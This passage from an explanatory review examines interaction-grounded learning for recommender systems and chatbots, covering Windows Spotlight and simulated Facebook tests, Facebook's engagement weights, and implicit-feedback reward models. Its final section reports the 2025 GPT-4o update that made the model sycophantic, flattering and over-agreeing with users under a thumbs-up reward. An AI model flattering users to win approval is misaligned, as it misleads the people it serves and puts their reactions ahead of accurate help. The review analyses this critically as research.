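Their own threshold is θ/M, where M is an upper limit on the sum of a reader's chances of liking each item and θ is a lower limit on the chance that they like their favourite. In the example, the threshold is 0.9/2.3 ≈ 0.39. The favourite just reaches it, while a neutral reaction can never give any item more than 1/(5 − 2.3) ≈ 0.37. For this to work, M must be less than K/2, where K is the number of items, and θ must be greater than M/(K − M). The designer therefore has to know more about the readers than the original rule required, or find a suitable threshold by trial.

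A second problem is that the learner can only estimate each probability. With a hard threshold at 0.4, an estimate of 0.399 gives a reward of 0 and one of 0.401 gives a reward of 1, so a tiny error can flip the decoded reward. Zhang and colleagues instead make the decoded reward rise gradually, from 0 at the midpoint between the highest value a neutral reaction can produce and θ/M, to 1 at θ/M. A small error in the estimate then causes only a limited error in the reward. With exact probabilities, the decoded reward never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so the policy with the highest decoded reward is also the best policy.

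With this change they prove that regret over T rounds grows at most on the order of T^(2/3). At that rate, eight times as many rounds produce about four times the total regret, so the average regret per round halves. Xie and colleagues had proved the same rate for an online version of the 2021 method, so letting each person have their own code does not worsen it. The proof still assumes that the feedback reveals the reward without error.

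The experiments support the slope less than the theory does. In a task with handwritten digits, the learner guessed the digit in an image and received another image in reply. The reply showed the next digit up if the guess was right and the next digit down if it was wrong, so a 5 meant success when the original digit was a 4 and failure when it was a 6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new images after 60,000 rounds, averaged over four runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

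| Algorithm | Hard threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Explores at random, then fixes its policy | 72.6 (1.5) | 75.9 (4.9) |
| Keeps adjusting its policy | 89.4 (4.0) | 90.3 (3.7) |

The gains of 3.3 and 0.9 points are small compared with the spread between runs, and four runs are too few to confirm them. The results do show that a learner can reach about 90% without ever seeing a label, and that, with either decoding method, continuing to adjust the policy helps far more.

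Zhang and colleagues also tried feedback in words. For each of 20,000 questions, a larger language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad ones. The larger model then simulated a satisfied or dissatisfied user commenting on the answer. The learner learned to choose better answers from these comments alone. A simulated user who follows instructions is probably easier to interpret than a real one, who may be polite about a bad answer or say nothing.

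*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, published by the same four authors in February 2026, extends the method to interactions with several steps. The learner makes a series of choices and receives feedback only at the end, as when a chatbot asks a clarifying question before it answers. The learner may now reach a situation in which every remaining action is equally good or bad. The feedback then carries no information about which action the learner took, so the learner cannot decode the reward, and the designer has to supply the value of such situations. The paper's example is a chatbot stuck on a generic "I don't know", which a designer could score as 0.

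Regret in this setting grows no faster than the order of T^(3/4), a weaker guarantee than in the single-step case. The learner must first find out how to reach each final situation often enough to learn what the feedback means there. In a synthetic three-step task where 30% of users gave reversed feedback, the average reward approached 0.7, and the best possible was 0.729. A second test used about 3,700 dialogues about booking restaurants and films. The learner chose a clarifying question and then a booking, with wrong options written by a language model, and its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

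Both theory papers treat the reward as either 0 or 1. IGL-P(3), the version that Maghakian and colleagues recommend for recommender systems, has a third state and a definitely negative signal, so the papers' guarantees do not cover it.

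## Replacing hand-written rewards in recommender systems

Maghakian and colleagues designed IGL-P to replace the formulas that engineers write to turn users' reactions into a reward. Their main example is Facebook's ranking algorithm, which from 2017 treated an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five times as valuable as a like (Merril and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, 2021).

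In 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that its internal scoring system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. The fall in comments slowed, but many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse. One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

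As a correction, Facebook's staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company made this change for civic and health information in 2020, but Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if it reduced engagement. This disagreement was about what the company wanted to maximise, so a better way of inferring satisfaction would not have settled it. According to the Cato Institute, Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, and people had used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry".

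In conference slides, Maghakian and colleagues also cite Twitter, which in 2023 weighted three kinds of engagement at 27, 1 and 0.5. They object that such weights can be arbitrary, need constant revision and are the same for everyone.

### A simulated Facebook

Maghakian and colleagues tested IGL-P(3) against two rewards modelled on Facebook's, one for emoji reactions other than likes and one for comments. They used posts from May to November 2016 by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times. The context was the outlet whose readers the learner served, and the action was the choice of a post. IGL-P(3) used "angry" as its definitely negative signal.

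IGL-P(3) served readers of all five news outlets about equally well. The learner that maximised emoji reactions also maximised dissatisfaction among CBS News and CNN readers, who often used emoji to express displeasure. The learner that maximised comments did the same among readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times. These results come from the learning curves in the paper's appendix. The main text is less reliable on individual groups because it discusses readers of TIME and the Huffington Post, which are not among the five outlets.

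The readers were simulated, and their feedback depended only on their group and the latent reward, so IGL-P's independence assumption was true by construction. The researchers also had to construct the "true" reward. They approximated it from the posts' reaction counts and a numerical representation of each outlet, without asking any readers whether they were satisfied.

The comparison also gave IGL-P(3) the information that "angry" was bad, while the emoji learner counted "angry" as a success. A hand-written formula that subtracted points for anger would have been a fairer baseline. Without one, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from learning each group's signals and how much from knowing that "angry" was bad.

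### Windows Spotlight

The other test used data from Windows Spotlight, a Microsoft product that recommends images to Windows users. Users could click, like or dislike an image, or do nothing. The production policy was a contextual bandit with a hand-written reward. According to the workshop paper by Maghakian and colleagues, the policy's designers had derived that reward from ten times as much historical data as IGL-P used.

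The table gives each kind of feedback as a multiple of the baseline's, with 95% intervals in brackets. The data come from two date ranges.

| Data and policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range, IGL-P(3) | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| First range, IGL-P(2) | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| Second range, IGL-P(3) | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
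| Second range, policy trained on clicks | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

In the first range, IGL-P(2) drew a third more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the production policy, which supports the case for a third reward state. All three intervals for IGL-P(3) include 1, so the data do not show whether it was better or worse than the production policy. It could have drawn anywhere from 25% fewer dislikes to 27% more.

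Maghakian and colleagues describe these results in three different ways. They call IGL-P(3) "equivalent" to the hand-written baseline in the caption, but the intervals are too wide to support that. They had written in the workshop paper that the same numbers "directionally" improved on the baseline. They say in the discussion section of the 2023 paper that IGL-P outperforms it, a claim that also appears in Microsoft Research's summary.

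The best evidence for outperformance is in the second range, though the paper appears to mislabel the baseline there. The caption identifies the baseline as the policy trained on clicks, but that policy has its own row, and a policy compared with itself would score exactly 1. On a conference poster, Maghakian and colleagues present the same three results for IGL-P(3) as a comparison with the production policy. This fits a remark in the workshop paper that the production policy earned more clicks than a policy trained to maximise clicks.

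If the poster is right, IGL-P(3) drew 8% fewer dislikes, about 3% more likes and 1% more clicks than the production policy. Dividing one row by the other shows that it drew about 30% fewer dislikes, 7% more likes and 3% more clicks than the policy trained on clicks. IGL-P(3) therefore clearly beat a reward based on clicks alone. It did modestly better than a carefully tuned formula in one period and showed no detectable difference in the other.

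The test probably used records of past interactions rather than live traffic. Maghakian and colleagues call the source "logged production data", although they later refer to an experiment "deployed" in a product, and Microsoft Research also uses the word "deployed". With logged data, researchers usually estimate how a new policy would have performed by reweighting the rounds in which the old policy happened to make the same choice. They cannot use this method to measure how people would respond to months of the new recommendations.

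Each user also gave feedback in only one interaction, so the learner could adapt to kinds of users, as described by the context, but could not learn from one person's history.

### What the designer still decides

In their article for AIhub, Maghakian and Saran conclude that IGL-P "eliminates the need for hand-engineering of reward functions". The designer of IGL-P(3) still has to decide or assume several things:

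- each person reacts to satisfaction in the same way whatever the content;
- every reader is indifferent to most items chosen at random, which depends partly on the items on offer;
- three reward states are enough;
- a particular kind of feedback never follows a good outcome;
- dissatisfied people give that feedback at a known rate, α;
- the context includes whatever makes people signal differently, such as their age.

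With IGL-P, the designer no longer has to choose a weight for every signal, which saves more work as the number of signals grows. If a site adds a "share" button, an engineer with a hand-written formula must choose a weight for it, whereas IGL-P can learn what a share means for different users.

The penalty for a dislike is the only weight still set by hand, and it depends on α. Unlike Facebook's five points for an emoji, α represents a fact about users that a company could estimate with a survey.

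Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, made similar choices when they inferred how much people valued Twitter notifications. They treated value as a hidden variable with two states and drew a diagram of how behaviours depend on one another. Their anchor, the behaviour whose relation to value they assumed, was pressing the "See less often" button. They assumed nobody does this on a notification they value. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by an algorithm were valuable.

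The results depended heavily on the diagram. When Milli and colleagues assumed that all behaviours were independent once value was known, most of the estimated probabilities were negative. They then added links for behaviours that the interface allows only after others, such as replying after opening a notification. With these links, a click lowered the probability that a user valued the notification from the assumed 50% to 32%, because people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". When they added that link as well, a click raised the probability to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%.

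The negative probabilities and the implausible effect of a click showed that the assumptions were wrong. IGL-P's formula can only return 0, 1 or the fixed penalty, so a wrong assumption may go unnoticed.

### Whether the decoded reward is satisfaction

IGL-P assumes that an item affects a reader's reaction only through a latent reward, which the designer takes to be satisfaction.

The learner can verify that reactions predict items, because it observes both. A designer can also partly test whether satisfaction is the only link between them. Suppose a certain kind of reader expresses satisfaction sometimes with a click and sometimes with a like. If IGL-P's assumptions hold, the ratio of clicks to likes for these readers must be the same for every item. A headline that draws many clicks but hardly any likes from them would show that something besides satisfaction affects their reactions.

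But a single hidden variable other than satisfaction could pass this test. Suppose a reader is curious about one of five headlines and always clicks on it, while the only article that would satisfy them has a dull headline that they never click. The click identifies the item with certainty, the reader is incurious about most items, and the reaction depends on the item only through curiosity. All the conditions of IGL-P(2) hold if we replace "satisfied" with "curious", so it would correctly learn to make this reader curious. Neither the Facebook simulation nor the Spotlight test measured satisfaction separately from people's reactions, so neither can show that IGL-P avoids clickbait.

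An "angry" reaction is an unreliable negative signal, because a reader may be angry about the events in a news report and glad to have read it. Suppose someone values every report on corruption but responds with "angry" to three in ten of them and "love" to the rest. With α at 0.2, the reports have an average decoded reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, and the learner stops showing them. Yet anger often does indicate a bad recommendation. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile content that users said made them feel worse. A designer who has only the "angry" button cannot distinguish anger at the news from anger at the recommendation.

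Maghakian and colleagues concede that more complex applications may need more than three reward states. More states would let the learner represent reactions such as "informed but upset", but the designer would still have to supply a way to recognise them.

Recommendations can also change the people who use a system and the content they see. IGL-P, like an ordinary contextual bandit, evaluates each choice by the reaction that follows it. The Polish party's shift towards negative posts took place over many months and in response to the ranking as a whole, so no single reader's reaction would have revealed it. Maghakian and colleagues argue in their slides that IGL-P can adapt as users and systems change. It keeps updating its decoder, so it could learn that a signal's meaning has changed. But if a feed gradually leads people to enjoy outrage, the updated decoder will count their enjoyment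 as success.

In their workshop paper, Maghakian and colleagues call evaluating IGL without a known reward an open challenge. They suggest checking the decoded reward against later outcomes whose meaning is clearer, such as subscription renewals, and speculate that it might predict these better than raw feedback does. The Spotlight test instead counted more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes as improvements, and so relied on the conventional meanings of the buttons. Milli and colleagues declined to evaluate their own measure by engagement because they had built it to differ from engagement. They recommend comparing such measures with surveys and studying why people press each button. Some Twitter users, for instance, marked a post as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

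Surveys could also supply the reward itself. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms extrapolate from users who state their preferences or answer surveys to those who do not. Few users answer, but their answers are at least about what they value. This approach is compatible with IGL-P, which Maghakian and colleagues note can use "definitely positive" feedback in the same way as definitely negative feedback. A favourable survey answer might qualify.

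### Implicit feedback in chatbots

Maghakian and Saran compared IGL with chatbot training in their 2023 article for AIhub. ChatGPT's developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns a reward function from people's explicit judgements of its answers. IGL could learn from any reaction, not only ratings. Maghakian and Saran proposed, but did not test, using IGL-P to account for differences between users, so that a chatbot would not overcorrect in response to one person's habits.

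Other researchers have since tried to learn rewards for chatbots from reactions such as copying an answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from two difficulties. A user who does not copy an answer may still have liked it, so the data contain no definite negatives. People also copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. They may copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it.

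Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to act. One model estimates the probability of satisfaction and another the probability of acting. For every answer the user did not copy, the method uses both estimates to calculate the probability that the user was satisfied anyway, and it trains the reward model on the result. Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if those calculated probabilities are correct.

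That condition is demanding. If users copy an answer 30% of the time, 60% might be satisfied and half of those copy it, or 50% might be satisfied and 60% of those copy it. Both cases produce the same copy rate, so distinguishing them requires a further restriction, as in IGL. Wang and colleagues report that ImplicitRM learned accurate reward models and improved the chatbots trained with them. However, they simulated the implicit feedback by hiding some of the ratings in three existing datasets.

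ImplicitRM assumes in advance what it means when a user copies an answer, whereas IGL-P would have to infer it. IGL-P could account for people copying factual answers more than conversational ones, because the user's question is part of the context, but not for people copying one answer to a question more readily than another for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, such as length.

Even explicit ratings can mislead. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had combined several changes and thought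 each may have contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

Sycophancy raises the same problem as clickbait. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If flattery pleases users when they react, an IGL learner could decode their reactions perfectly and still learn to flatter them. Neither Wang and colleagues nor OpenAI tested IGL.
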